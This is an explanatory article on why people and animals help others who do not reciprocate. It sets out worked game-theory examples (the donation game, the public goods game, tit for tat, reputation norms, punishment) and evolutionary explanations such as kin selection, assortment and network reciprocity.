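# Prosocial behaviour versus cooperation: helping agents who do not reciprocate

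## What it means to help someone who does not help back

Prosocial behaviour is action that benefits other people, and a good part of it goes to people who will never give anything back. A driver who stops in slow traffic to let a car out of a side road loses a few seconds to help someone they will almost certainly never meet again. Someone who sends money to victims of a distant disaster is in the same position, at greater expense. Bshary and Raihani (2017), in *Helping in humans and other animals*, give both as examples of help where it is unclear how any benefit could come back to the helper.

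Helping someone who does not help back is common, but it fits badly with the best-developed theory of why unrelated individuals help each other. That theory comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and from evolutionary biology, which borrowed game theory's tools. Both fields usually explain cooperation as exchange, in which one party helps because the other has helped or is likely to. This does not explain help that brings no return. How large a puzzle remains depends on what counts as help and what counts as a loss to the helper, and the disciplines disagree about both.

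### Cooperation, prosocial behaviour and altruism

Psychologists often leave the terms undefined. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, collected 273 articles on the subject, published in four psychology journals between 2010 and 2021, and found a definition in only 70 of them. Those definitions differ. Some authors call an act prosocial if the actor intends to benefit someone, others if it actually benefits someone. Praying in private for a sick friend is prosocial by the first definition but probably not by the second. Flattering the boss to win a promotion is prosocial by both if the boss enjoys it. Other authors define prosocial behaviour as whatever the actor's society values, which could include an attack on a neighbouring group.

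Researchers disagree more sharply about altruism, the narrower term. Psychologists who follow Daniel Batson define it as a motive whose ultimate goal is another's welfare, which rules out the flattering employee. Economists tend to define an altruistic act as one in which the actor gives up something, usually money, and others benefit economically.

Biologists leave out motives and measure the helper's loss in offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* takes some of its best examples from insects, which presumably have no conscious intentions. A sterile worker ant, for instance, leaves no young and spends its life helping the queen to reproduce. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) sort social behaviour by its effect on the lifetime reproduction of the actor and the recipient. They call it altruism if the actor loses and the recipient gains,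 and mutual benefit if both gain. Either counts as cooperation if natural selection favours the behaviour at least partly because it benefits the recipient. Elephant dung is useful to dung beetles, but elephants would produce it anyway, so West and colleagues do not count producing it as cooperation.

"Reciprocal altruism", the biologist Robert Trivers's name for taking turns at helping, is not altruism on this scheme, because each party gives something up now but gets more back later, so both gain over a lifetime. West and colleagues criticise research on humans on similar grounds, since much of it measures the helper's losses only over the short term. Suppose a volunteer gives away ten euros in a laboratory. Economists would call the act altruistic as soon as the money changes hands, but biologists could not yet classify it, because generosity may bring the volunteer friends or a good reputation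 over the following forty years. An economist who reports that altruism towards strangers is common and a biologist who replies that selection hardly ever favours altruism between non-relatives can therefore both be right.

Some terms describe helping without assuming that the recipient will help back. In *Distinguishing four fundamental approaches to the evolution of helping*, Bshary and Bergmüller use "investment" for any behaviour that lowers the actor's immediate payoff and raises the recipient's, whatever happens afterwards. They also distinguish one individual's behaviour from the interaction between two. In their terms, someone who invests in a partner and never gets a return has behaved cooperatively, but the interaction was not cooperation. Prosocial behaviour, in its broadest sense, is likewise any action that benefits others, whatever the motive and whether or not anything comes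 back.

### Help with and without conditions

A single helpful act does not show what rule the helper follows. A conditional cooperator helps if others help, or if it expects them to, and otherwise withholds help. The standard example is tit for tat, a strategy for repeated encounters that starts by helping and then copies the partner's last move. An unconditional cooperator helps whatever others do. Tit for tat and an unconditional cooperator behave identically with a partner who always helps, however many rounds they play. With a partner who never helps, both help in the first round, but only the unconditional cooperator helps after that.

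Help is unconditional, as the word is used here, if it does not depend on how the recipient behaves. A donor may still give only to earthquake victims, or only to people living nearby. Bshary and Bergmüller note that biologists who study the ecology of helping usually assume that help may depend on the recipient's outward features but not on what the recipient does. Game theorists, by contrast, have mostly studied strategies that respond to the partner's behaviour, because those strategies give the helper some protection against being exploited.

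### Three kinds of non-reciprocator

A non-reciprocator is anyone who receives help and gives none back. Some could return it but choose not to, and they are called free riders when the help is a shared good that a whole group produces. Others cannot return it, such as a hunter with a broken leg or a disaster victim who will never learn the donor's name. Very often the helper does not know whether the recipient is unwilling or unable to reciprocate.

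People seem to care a great deal about whether someone who fails to contribute is unwilling or unable. Delton, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) tested this in *The Psychosemantics of Free Riding* using memory errors. Participants learned about several members of a group and later tried to recall who did what. If they kept confusing certain members with each other, they had probably put those members in the same category. When two sets of members contributed equally little, participants categorised people as free riders only if they had held back on purpose. When intentions were the same but contributions differed, participants did not sort people into free riders and contributors, though they did some sorting by competence.

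Delton and colleagues explain this by comparing the harm done by two kinds of mistake. Someone who takes a free rider for a cooperator loses one contribution and will probably find out next time, but if they take an unlucky cooperator for a free rider and withdraw help, the other responds in kind and both lose a long run of mutual benefit. Bad luck was also common in the conditions under which human psychology evolved. Illness and injury keep hunter-gatherers from contributing for weeks or months, and among the Ache of Paraguay men come home empty-handed from four hunts in ten. Much help to people who cannot reciprocate is therefore delayed reciprocity, because they can help in return once they recover. Permanent disability is harder for theory to explain, and Delton and colleagues note that the selection pressures are different in that case.

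Uncertainty about intentions changes behaviour too. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, had people play repeated games in which chance sometimes altered a player's chosen move. Players cooperated more when they could see what their partners had meant to do, and about as much as in games without these accidents. Most of these players responded only to intentions. But intentions are easier to fake outside a laboratory. Goodman (2023), in *The problem of opportunity*, distinguishes the act of free-riding from free riders as a kind of individual, and models individuals who pass for cooperators until a partner has helped them and then defect.

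Evidence about helping one kind of non-reciprocator may not apply to another. People who refuse to help those who exploit them might still help someone who is too sick to reciprocate. Generosity towards the sick is likewise weak evidence that people would tolerate exploitation. Patience with a partner whose motives are unclear may only be caution about making a serious mistake.

### The donation game and the public goods game

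The simplest formal setting for these questions is the donation game, in which each of two players decides whether to help the other. Helping lowers the giver's payoff by c and raises the receiver's by b, with b larger than c. If c is 1 and b is 3, each player gains 2 when both help and 0 when neither does. When only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other player gains 3.

If the partner helps, a player gets 2 by helping and 3 by not helping. If the partner does not help, the player gets −1 by helping and 0 by not helping. Withholding help is better by 1 in both cases, which is the cost of helping. An action that gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the others do, is a dominant strategy. If both players follow it, both get 0 when they could have had 2, which makes the donation game a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the most studied game in the field. Bshary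 and Raihani conclude that helping in such a game is an investment that only future benefits can make up for.

Someone who helps a non-reciprocator for ten rounds ends 10 down, and the recipient ends 30 up. Together they are 20 better off than if nobody had helped, but the recipient gets all of the benefit. If the recipient is unable to help, only the helper has a decision to make, so the usual remedy of withholding help until the partner reciprocates cannot work.

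The public goods game extends the same problem to groups. Four players each have 20 tokens and choose how many to put into a common pool, keeping the rest. Each token in the pool gives every player 0.4 tokens, whether or not they contributed. If each player puts in either everything or nothing, the results are as follows.

| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with |
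|---|---|---|
| Four | 32 | – |
| Three | 24 | 44 |
| Two | 16 | 36 |
| One | 8 | 28 |
| None | – | 20 |

Each token in the pool produces 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.4 to the person who contributed it, so contributing all 20 leaves a player 12 tokens worse off, whatever the others do. If the other three contribute everything, the fourth player gets 32 by joining them and 44 by free riding. Giving nothing is therefore the dominant strategy, but if everyone follows it, each player ends with 20 instead of the 32 they would get if everyone contributed fully. A player who contributes everything when the others give nothing ends with 8 instead of 20, while the other three gain 8 each.

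Everyone in this game starts with the same 20 tokens, so a player who puts in nothing is unwilling rather than unable. Some of these players would give nothing whatever their partners gave, while others would give if they expected their partners to. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gaechter and Fehr tried to separate these types by asking people how much they would contribute at different levels of giving by others. About a third were complete free riders, and half gave more when others gave more.

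Whether contributing to a shared good poses a dilemma depends on the payoffs. West and colleagues describe a group of two in which every unit contributed returns 1.5 units to each member. A contributor gains half a unit for each unit given, even if the partner gives nothing. Some theorists have called this contribution altruistic because the partner gains more, but the contributor still benefits from making it. The return may also depend on reaching a threshold. In an example from Bshary and Raihani, four players share a good worth 8 units if at least two of them contribute 1 unit each, and get nothing otherwise. A player who knows that exactly one other will contribute does better to contribute as well, giving up 1 unit to receive 2. Bshary and Raihani suspect that many human public goods are more like this than like the version laboratories mostly use, in which each token contributed brings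 a fixed return.

### What the numbers measure

The figures in both games are payoffs, amounts of some resource such as money or tokens. Economists assume that payoffs translate into utility, which measures how well an outcome satisfies the player's own preferences, and that players maximise utility. Biologists assume that payoffs translate into fitness, the number of surviving offspring, and that strategies which raise fitness on average will spread. The same act can affect payoff, utility and fitness differently. A giver who values each unit the other player receives at half a unit of their own loses 1 in payoff by helping in the donation game but gains 0.5 in utility, so withholding help is not a dominant strategy for them. A laboratory session cannot establish how helping affects the giver's fitness.

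People explaining help may also be answering different questions. Bshary and Bergmüller give the example of someone paying for an unrelated companion in a restaurant. An evolutionary theorist looks for the lifetime benefit that allows such behaviour to persist. An ecologist points out that humans are long-lived and social, so the two will probably meet again. A game theorist writes down the costs and benefits and looks for ways the payer could force a return, and a cognitive scientist checks whether giving makes the payer feel good. These answers are compatible. West and colleagues make the same point with the biologists' distinction between proximate explanations, which describe the mechanism behind a behaviour, and ultimate explanations, which describe its effect on fitness. The payer's good feeling is a proximate explanation, and an ultimate one is still needed to explain why people have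 that feeling.

These different starting points lead to four views of help to non-reciprocators, and some of them are compatible. The first is that unconditional help is a losing strategy, because those who take help without giving any do better than those who give, and so displace them. The second is that such help can benefit the helper in ways the simple games leave out, such as through a good reputation or the chance to choose better partners. The third is that people value helping for its own sake, so they can lose money and still be better off by their own standards. The fourth is that people learned the habit of helping in repeated dealings where others reciprocated, and still follow it where others do not.

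## The view that unconditional help is a losing strategy

Theorists of cooperation mostly expect unconditional helpers to die out. *The evolution of cooperation and diversity by integrated indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues, 2023) describes conditional cooperation as the standard paradigm of the field. The simplest version of the argument against unconditional help concerns strangers who meet once. Theorists have extended it to people who meet repeatedly, people who know each other by reputation, and groups. In these settings, unconditional helpers can endanger other cooperators as well as themselves.

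### A single encounter

In a large, well-mixed population, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Suppose each member plays the donation game once, and a share x, the cooperators, always help, while the rest, the defectors, never do. Any player then meets a cooperator with probability x and can expect to receive bx. Cooperators also lose c by helping, so their expected payoff is bx − c, while defectors can expect bx.

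If b is 3 and c is 1, and nine people in ten cooperate, cooperators earn 1.7 on average and defectors earn 2.7. If only one in ten cooperates, cooperators earn −0.7 and defectors earn 0.3. Cooperators in a mostly cooperative population earn far more than defectors in a population of mostly defectors, but within any one population cooperators earn exactly 1 less than defectors.

Theorists usually work out the long-run effect with replicator dynamics, which García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, describe as the standard model. A strategy's share of the population grows or shrinks in proportion to the gap between its payoff and the average payoff. The average here is (b − c)x, and cooperators fall short of it by c(1 − x), so their share changes at the rate

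dx/dt = −c x(1 − x).

This is negative whenever both strategies are present, and it does not depend on the benefit b, so cooperators would decline just as fast if each act of help did a hundred times as much good. With c at 1, they fall from 99 per cent of the population to 1 per cent in about nine units of time. The defectors' payoff falls from 2.97 to 0.03 over the same period, because few cooperators are left to exploit.

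This argument does not depend on genes for helping. Requejo-Martínez (2013) notes in *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* that in models of culture and social learning, birth and death represent people changing strategy during their lifetimes. In these models, cooperation disappears because people copy whoever earns more.

### Repeated encounters

Partners who will meet again can make their help depend on past behaviour, but only if they do not know which meeting will be the last. In a known last round, neither partner has anything to lose by defecting. Both can foresee this, so they also have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists therefore assume a fixed chance of another round after each one. If that chance is 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average.

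The best-known strategy for such games is tit for tat, made famous by a computer tournament. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, recount how the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked game theorists to submit programs and had every program play every other for 200 rounds. Tit for tat won, and Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton then used it to argue that cooperation could evolve among selfish individuals. García and Traulsen caution that a different field of entrants could have produced a different winner. Tit for tat never defects more often than its opponent, so it cannot outscore the opponent in any single match, and it won on its total over all matches.

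The table below gives the expected total payoffs over ten rounds with b at 3 and c at 1.

| | Against always cooperate | Against tit for tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate earns | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Tit for tat earns | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| Always defect earns | 30 | 3 | 0 |

In a population of tit for tat players, a lone defector gains 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while everyone else earns 20. Even in short games, defection fails against tit for tat whenever the chance of another round exceeds c/b. Here c/b is one third, which corresponds to an average of one and a half rounds.

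A population of defectors is also stable against small disturbances. A lone tit for tat player among defectors earns −1, while each defector earns 0. Tit for tat players earn more than defectors only once they make up more than one eighteenth of the population, about 5.6 per cent, because they then meet each other often enough. Unconditional cooperators have no such threshold. If the rest of the population are all defectors, unconditional cooperators earn less than them whatever their share of the population, and the gap is ten times that of a single encounter.

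### How unconditional helpers let defectors in

A newcomer who always cooperates in a population of tit for tat players behaves just as they do and also earns 20, so selection neither favours nor disfavours it. Biologists call such a newcomer a neutral mutant. Its share of the population can rise or fall by chance, which is called drift.

If drift raises the share of unconditional cooperators to y and everyone else plays tit for tat, a lone defector earns 30 from each unconditional cooperator and 3 from each tit for tat player, an average of 3 + 27y. Everyone else earns 20. A defector therefore does better than the others once y exceeds 17/27, about 63 per cent. Longer games raise this threshold only slightly, to two thirds at most, because a defector who receives 3 in two thirds of rounds averages 2 a round, the same as each of two cooperators who help one another.

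Cooperation can survive crossing the 63 per cent line. If a share d of the population defects, unconditional cooperators earn 20 − 30d and tit for tat players earn 20 − 21d. Unconditional cooperators therefore decline faster, which leaves defectors with fewer people to exploit. In a population of 80 per cent unconditional cooperators and 20 per cent tit for tat players, a trace of defectors grows to about 30 per cent under replicator dynamics, then dwindles as exploitable players become scarce. The remaining population is roughly 31 per cent unconditional cooperators and 69 per cent tit for tat players.

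Cooperation recovers only if there are enough tit for tat players at the start. If their share of the population is z, they earn d(18z − 1) more than the average, so their share grows if z is above one eighteenth and shrinks if it is below. Once unconditional cooperators exceed about 94 per cent of a population in which everyone else plays tit for tat, a few defectors are enough to end cooperation permanently.

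Unconditional helpers thus harm conditional cooperators. In the example where cooperation recovers, tit for tat players earn only 13.7 instead of 20 when defection is at its height. If everyone had played tit for tat, defectors could not have spread and these players would have lost almost nothing. Conditional cooperators protect each other by withholding help from defectors, and unconditional helpers weaken that protection by continuing to help defectors.

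Unconditional cooperation may spread even without luck. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* considers players who sometimes defect by mistake. After a mistake, two tit for tat players can retaliate against each other for many rounds, whereas unconditional cooperators keep cooperating. In this setting, unconditional cooperators easily invade a tit for tat population, but defectors soon undermine them.

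### Cycles of cooperation and defection

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, modelled finite populations of defectors, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators, with a steady supply of mutants. The populations cycled from defection to tit for tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection. Yet a population could spend nearly all of its time playing tit for tat. Tit for tat can spread among defectors only once its share of the population passes a small threshold, and random fluctuations can carry it past that threshold in a finite population but not in an infinite one.

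The optimistic part of this result depends partly on the choice of strategies. García and Traulsen point out that two of the three are cooperative, which gives cooperation an advantage when selection is weak and strategies are about equally common. Cooperation still evolved when they included every strategy that responds to the partner's last move, but at a somewhat lower level. They had already found, in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2012), that cooperation also falls under reasonable alternatives to the usual assumption that every mutation is equally likely.

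García and van Veelen (2016) proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* that replacing tit for tat with a cleverer strategy does not end the cycle. Every equilibrium of the repeated game (a state in which nobody can gain by being the only one to switch strategy) is open to indirect invasion if the chance of another round is high enough and individual interests conflict with collective ones. In an indirect invasion, a neutral mutant drifts into a population, and its presence then gives a second mutant an advantage.

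*In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) shows why cooperative equilibria are vulnerable. Any strategy that sustains some cooperation can be altered to react to a partner's defection exactly as it would have reacted to cooperation. In a population playing the original strategy, the altered one behaves identically, because the occasions on which the two would differ never arise. The altered strategy can therefore spread by drift, and defectors can exploit it. The simplest case is an unconditional cooperator in a tit for tat population. While everyone cooperates, the threat that deters defectors goes unused, so selection does not maintain it.

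In García and van Veelen's 2018 simulations, cooperation repeatedly rose and collapsed, which is consistent with the theorem. Each strategy was a small program that mutation could alter or extend without limit. The populations had 512 or 1,024 players, who met for four rounds on average.

A population that always defects can also be displaced. A strategy that defects first and then copies its partner does as well as the defectors around it, because it never meets any cooperation to copy. If it becomes common enough through random drift, a strategy that cooperates for two rounds and then copies its partner can draw it into lasting cooperation. Van Veelen and García found that this changes if complexity slightly reduces a strategy's payoff. Always defecting then becomes the only evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that outperforms any rare mutant. But when the reduction is very small,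 simulated populations still move away from defection.

### How much help a stable strategy can give

No strategy is safe forever, but some support full cooperation as an equilibrium. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) work out how sharply one such group, called partner strategies, must react to defection. A partner strategy is never the first to defect, and the other player can't do better against it than by cooperating throughout.

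If players remember only the last round, a partner strategy may still help after a defection with a probability of at most 1 − c/b. If b is 3 and c is 1, this maximum is two thirds. At that rate, a persistent defector receives 2 per round on average, the same as they would receive under mutual cooperation, so they gain nothing by defecting.

If players only count how often their partner cooperated, the condition for longer memories is that the chance of helping drops by at least c/(nb) for every defection in the last n rounds. If b = 3c, a player who remembers three rounds may help with a probability of up to 8/9 after one defection, 7/9 after two and 2/3 after three. In simulations with memories of up to three rounds, evolution strongly favoured partner strategies.

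Always cooperating fails this test because its chance of helping never drops. The theory therefore allows substantial help to people who have defected, provided they get less than cooperators do. Someone who helps a partner two times in three and gets nothing back still loses two thirds of a unit a round. The strategy discourages defection by partners who respond to incentives, but it does not reduce the helper's losses to partners who defect regardless or cannot help.

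### Reputation

People can also reciprocate without meeting twice, if they learn how others have behaved. Theorists call this indirect reciprocity. For example, Alice helps Bob, and Carol later helps Alice because she has heard about it. In most models everyone has a good or bad reputation, and conditional cooperators, usually called discriminators in this setting, help only people with a good reputation. The outcome depends on the rule observers use to update a donor's reputation.

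Nowak and Sigmund (1998) introduced the simplest such rule, image scoring, in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*. Anyone who helps earns a good reputation, and anyone who refuses earns a bad one. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) gives a condition for cooperation, γq > c/b, where γ is the weight a player gives to future payoffs, q is the chance that a partner can see the player's reputation, c is what a helper gives up, and b is what the recipient gains. Both γ and q matter because a good reputation benefits a helper only if there are later interactions and the next donor knows about it. If b is 3 and c is 1, γq must exceed one third.

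A discriminator who rightly refuses to help a defector gets a bad reputation, because observers see only the refusal. The discriminator saves 1 by refusing but may lose 3 at the next meeting. Unconditional helpers never face this loss, so they can do better than discriminators. As they spread, defectors find plenty of people willing to help them. *A tale of two defectors* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2003) showed that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once players make errors.

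Their preferred alternative was standing, a rule proposed by the economist Robert Sugden. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by failing to help someone else in good standing, so refusing to help a defector does no damage. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, studied a harsher rule, stern judging, under which helping a person with a bad reputation damages the helper's own. In their model, groups with different rules competed, and stern judging won. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) compares these rules with a fourth, shunning. All four give a good reputation to donors who help a good recipient and a bad one to donors who refuse, so they differ only in how observers judge a donor who meets a bad recipient.

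| Rule | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

An unconditional helper fares differently under each rule. Under simple standing, a donor who helps a defector loses 1 but keeps a good reputation. Under stern judging, the donor loses 1 and also gets a bad reputation, which may mean missing out on 3 at the next meeting, for a total loss of up to 4. A donor who refuses the same defector loses nothing and keeps a good reputation. Under shunning, the donor gets a bad reputation whether or not they help the defector, so refusing only avoids the loss of 1.

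Theorists do not agree on which rule is best. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* describes the "leading eight" rules, which sustain nearly full cooperation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) compares two of them, simple standing and stern judging. Under both, a donor can refuse to help a defector without being blamed, but only stern judging penalises a donor who helps one. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) suggests a compromise in which a donor's reputation stays the same whether or not they help a bad recipient. The case for refusing to help defectors is much stronger than the case for condemning those who help them.

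Stern judging also works only if observers agree. *Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness* (2025) analyses a model in which observers form their own opinions and sometimes make mistakes. Under stern judging, opinions about everyone in the model settle halfway between good and bad, and the rule no longer gives any strategy an advantage. Such a reputation system would punish help to defectors no more reliably than help to anyone else.

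Even a good rule does not solve the problem of drift. If everyone helps and nobody has a bad reputation, discriminators and unconditional helpers behave identically, just as in a population of tit for tat players. Sasaki and colleagues explain that most modellers avoid this problem by adding errors to their models. A few people then acquire bad reputations by accident, and discriminators keep the resources they would have used to help them.

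Their own model avoids errors by combining two motives. Players who received help in the previous round help the next person regardless of that person's reputation, while the others help only people with good reputations. Under one rule for assigning reputations, these players reach a stable mixture with defectors, and unconditional cooperators cannot invade. With b at 3 and c at 1, half the population are defectors, and players help 37.5 per cent of the time. So some help to free riders can survive among randomly matched strangers, but only from players who have just been helped themselves.

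All these rules rate donors on what they did, and the basic versions have no way to record why. Someone too ill to help gets the same mark as someone who refuses. A rule that protects cooperators from free riders can therefore cut off people who were only unlucky. Delton and colleagues thought human psychology had evolved to avoid this mistake.

### Punishment and second-order free riders

Conditional cooperation in groups can harm contributors as well as free riders. In a pair, a player who withholds help affects only the partner who defected. In the four-player public goods game described earlier, each token a player withholds costs each of the other three 0.4 tokens, whether or not they contributed. Theorists have therefore looked at penalties aimed at free riders alone. In a standard model, which *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026)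 uses, a punisher contributes to the pool and then pays a cost to impose a larger fine on each member who did not contribute.

Suppose a punisher in the four-player game pays 2 tokens to take 6 from a free rider. Three players each contribute all 20 of their tokens and the fourth contributes nothing, so before any fines each contributor has 24 tokens and the free rider has 44. The table shows final payoffs for different numbers of punishers.

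| Contributors who punish | Each punisher ends with | Each other contributor ends with | The free rider ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 22 | – | 26 |
| Two | 22 | 24 | 32 |
| One | 22 | 24 | 38 |
| None | – | 24 | 44 |

The free rider would have earned 32 tokens by contributing. Free riding earns less than that if three contributors punish, the same if two do, and more if only one does. But each contributor ends up with 2 more tokens by leaving the punishment to others. Deterrence is itself a shared good, because it benefits everyone who contributes to the pool but only the punishers pay for it. Theorists use the term "second-order free riders" for cooperators who do not punish, even those who put all their tokens into the pool. The term includes unconditional cooperators who never punish anyone.

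If everyone contributes, punishers have nobody to fine, and both kinds of cooperator earn 32. Non-punishers can then spread by drift, as unconditional cooperators do among tit for tat players. The group problem is worse once free riders appear. Tit for tat players do better than unconditional cooperators when defectors are around because they stop helping them, whereas punishers do worse than other contributors because they pay to fine free riders. Selection within the group therefore works against punishers, even though they keep free riding in check.

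Proposed solutions have been only partly successful. *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment* (2025) finds that feedback between the state of the population and the game can partly ease the second-order problem under certain conditions. Letting people opt out of the joint project for a modest fixed income is more effective. García and Traulsen describe models in which defectors prevail if participation is compulsory, but punishers become the most common type in the long run if it is voluntary.

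That result in turn assumes that people punish only free riders. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) reviews models in which players can also punish contributors, and in these models punishment can stop promoting cooperation. Such antisocial punishment was widespread in experiments with sixteen groups of participants from different places. Cooperators also become less willing to punish free riders who can retaliate.

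### The assumptions behind the result

The argument against unconditional help rests on a few assumptions, whose effects are clearest in a single encounter. In that encounter, cooperators and defectors both receive bx, but only cooperators lose c. García and van Veelen observe that any mechanism that saves cooperators must ensure that they receive help more often than defectors do.

Random matching rules this out. If cooperators meet each other more often than by chance, by an amount r, they receive rb more than defectors do, and they do better overall when rb exceeds c. With b at 3 and c at 1, r must be above one third. This condition is Hamilton's rule, which biologists first applied to help between relatives. Requejo-Martínez notes that it holds more generally, whenever enough of the benefits helpers produce go to other helpers. Fixed neighbours alone may not be enough for unconditional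 helpers. In *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games*, Szolnoki and Perc (2012) placed players on a grid. When returns on contributions were low, unconditional cooperators soon died out, and only the most cautious conditional cooperators survived to drive out the defectors.

The constant loss of c also depends on benefits being additive, meaning that each act of help adds b to the recipient's payoff however much others help. Shared goods with a threshold, like the one in Bshary and Raihani's example, break this assumption, so helping can leave the helper better off at some levels of cooperation but not at others.

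In the models, strategies spread by replicator dynamics according to their material payoffs, so any pleasure a helper takes in another's gain is not counted. García and Traulsen therefore treat social preferences as a proximate explanation of cooperation and look to evolutionary models for the ultimate one. There is less reason to demand an ultimate explanation for behaviour that people learn, unless they actually copy those who earn the most.

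Finally, players in the basic models cannot choose their partners. A tit for tat player can stop helping a defector but cannot leave for a better partner, and an unconditional helper cannot attract more generous partners by being known as generous. If players could do either, helpers and defectors would no longer draw partners from the same pool, and a helper who lost 1 to a defector might gain more than that from the next partner.

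## The view that helping non-reciprocators can pay

The case against unconditional help rests on the assumptions just described and on one more, that players lose nothing when others do badly. If any of these assumptions fails, helping a non-reciprocator may still benefit the helper. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) argues that natural selection opposes cooperation unless a specific mechanism supports it, and describes five: kin selection, direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity, networks and group selection. Direct and indirect reciprocity are forms of exchange. The other three, and some that Nowak's list omits, can reward people who help without conditions. But the reward often comes from someone other than the recipient, or from the helper's own act, and it is then debatable whether the help is unreciprocated.

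### Helpers who mostly meet other helpers

Cooperators do better than defectors when their chance of meeting a cooperator exceeds a defector's chance by more than c/b, which is one third when b is 3 and c is 1. If a fraction r of meetings pair players of the same kind and the rest are random, this difference equals r. Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza studied a model with this kind of sorting, and *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* presents it alongside Hamilton's rule. If r is one half and one player in ten cooperates, cooperators meet each other 55 per cent of the time and defectors meet cooperators 5 per cent of the time. Cooperators then earn 0.65 and defectors 0.15, compared with −0.7 and 0.3 under random meeting. The difference in chances stays at one half as cooperators become more common, so they keep spreading until no defectors remain.

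Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, extend this reasoning to groups by counting what players get from their own acts separately from what they get from other players' acts. In the four-player public goods game, someone who contributes all 20 tokens loses a net 12 and receives 8 from each partner who does the same. Contributors therefore do better than free riders across the whole population if they have, on average, over 1.5 more contributors among their three partners than free riders have. Free riders still earn more within any mixed group, but contributors can earn more overall because they tend to be in groups with more contributors.

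Sorting can also work against helpers. If every group contains exactly one contributor, each free rider has a contributing partner but no contributor does. Fletcher and Doebeli show that free riders then do better than contributors, even in games where contributors get back more than they put in.

The best-known source of sorting is family. In Hamilton's rule (Hamilton 1964), r is the probability that two relatives share a given gene by descent, which is one half for full siblings, a quarter for grandparents and grandchildren, and an eighth for full cousins. If the benefit b is three times the cost c, a gene for helping siblings can spread but a gene for helping grandchildren cannot, and help to cousins requires a benefit more than eight times the cost. The recipient need never return anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that animals need not recognise their relatives, because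 a habit of helping whoever is nearby is enough if relatives live close together. Cuckoos exploit such habits, and the birds that raise their chicks get nothing in return.

Helping can pay even without relatedness. Fletcher and Doebeli imagine bacteria with two different genes, either of which makes its carrier produce a useful enzyme. An experimenter always pairs carriers of one gene with carriers of the other, and pairs non-producers with each other. Carriers never help others with the same gene, yet both genes spread because only producers receive the enzyme.

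Helping a defector still brings no gain in itself. In the example where r is one half and one player in ten cooperates, 45 per cent of a cooperator's partners are defectors, and the cooperator loses 1 by helping each of them. A cooperator who could recognise defectors and refuse to help them would earn 1.1 instead of 0.65. Sorting thus makes unconditional help beneficial on average, mainly by keeping helpers away from non-reciprocators. *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* makes the general point that selection can favour cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma only if others reliably reciprocate it. The clearest exception is help to relatives, because copies of the helper's genes can benefit even if the helper is worse off over its whole lifetime.

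The sorting itself also needs an explanation, and Fletcher and Doebeli regard this as the real problem of altruism. One of their examples of sorting is tit for tat, which directs help towards cooperators by withholding it from defectors. This kind of sorting cannot support unconditional help, because it exists only while players help conditionally.

### Neighbours

Sorting can arise without conditional helping if people interact with the same few neighbours and copy them. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) models unconditional cooperators and defectors on networks where each player has k neighbours. A cooperator gives up c for every neighbour, and each neighbour receives b. When a random player dies, the neighbours compete for the empty place, and those with higher payoffs are more likely to fill it. If b/c exceeds k, a single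 cooperator in a population of N players has a greater than 1/N chance of taking over, where 1/N is the chance it would have if its strategy made no difference.

The reason is the competition for an empty place. A cooperator next to it has, on average, one more cooperator among its other neighbours than a rival defector. The cooperator receives an extra b but loses c for each of its k neighbours, so it does better if b is greater than ck. This is in effect Hamilton's rule with 1/k in place of r. With b at 3 and c at 1, cooperation is favoured on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not on a grid where everyone has four.

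The rule assumes large populations and payoffs that only slightly affect survival. It also depends on how strategies spread. If players occasionally reconsider and either keep their own strategy or imitate a neighbour, b/c must exceed k + 2, so our example fails even on a ring. If successful players reproduce first and their offspring replace a random neighbour, Ohtsuki and colleagues find that cooperators never gain an advantage. A cooperator and a defector who compete to reproduce are then neighbours, so the cooperator helps its rival.

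Later work relaxes the assumption that all links are equally strong. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) replaces k with an "effective degree", a count of neighbours that takes link strength into account. Someone with a hundred acquaintances and two close friends may have a low effective degree. *The resource cost of cooperative invasion* (2026) finds that well-chosen link strengths can bring the required ratio of b to c close to one, even when successful players reproduce first.

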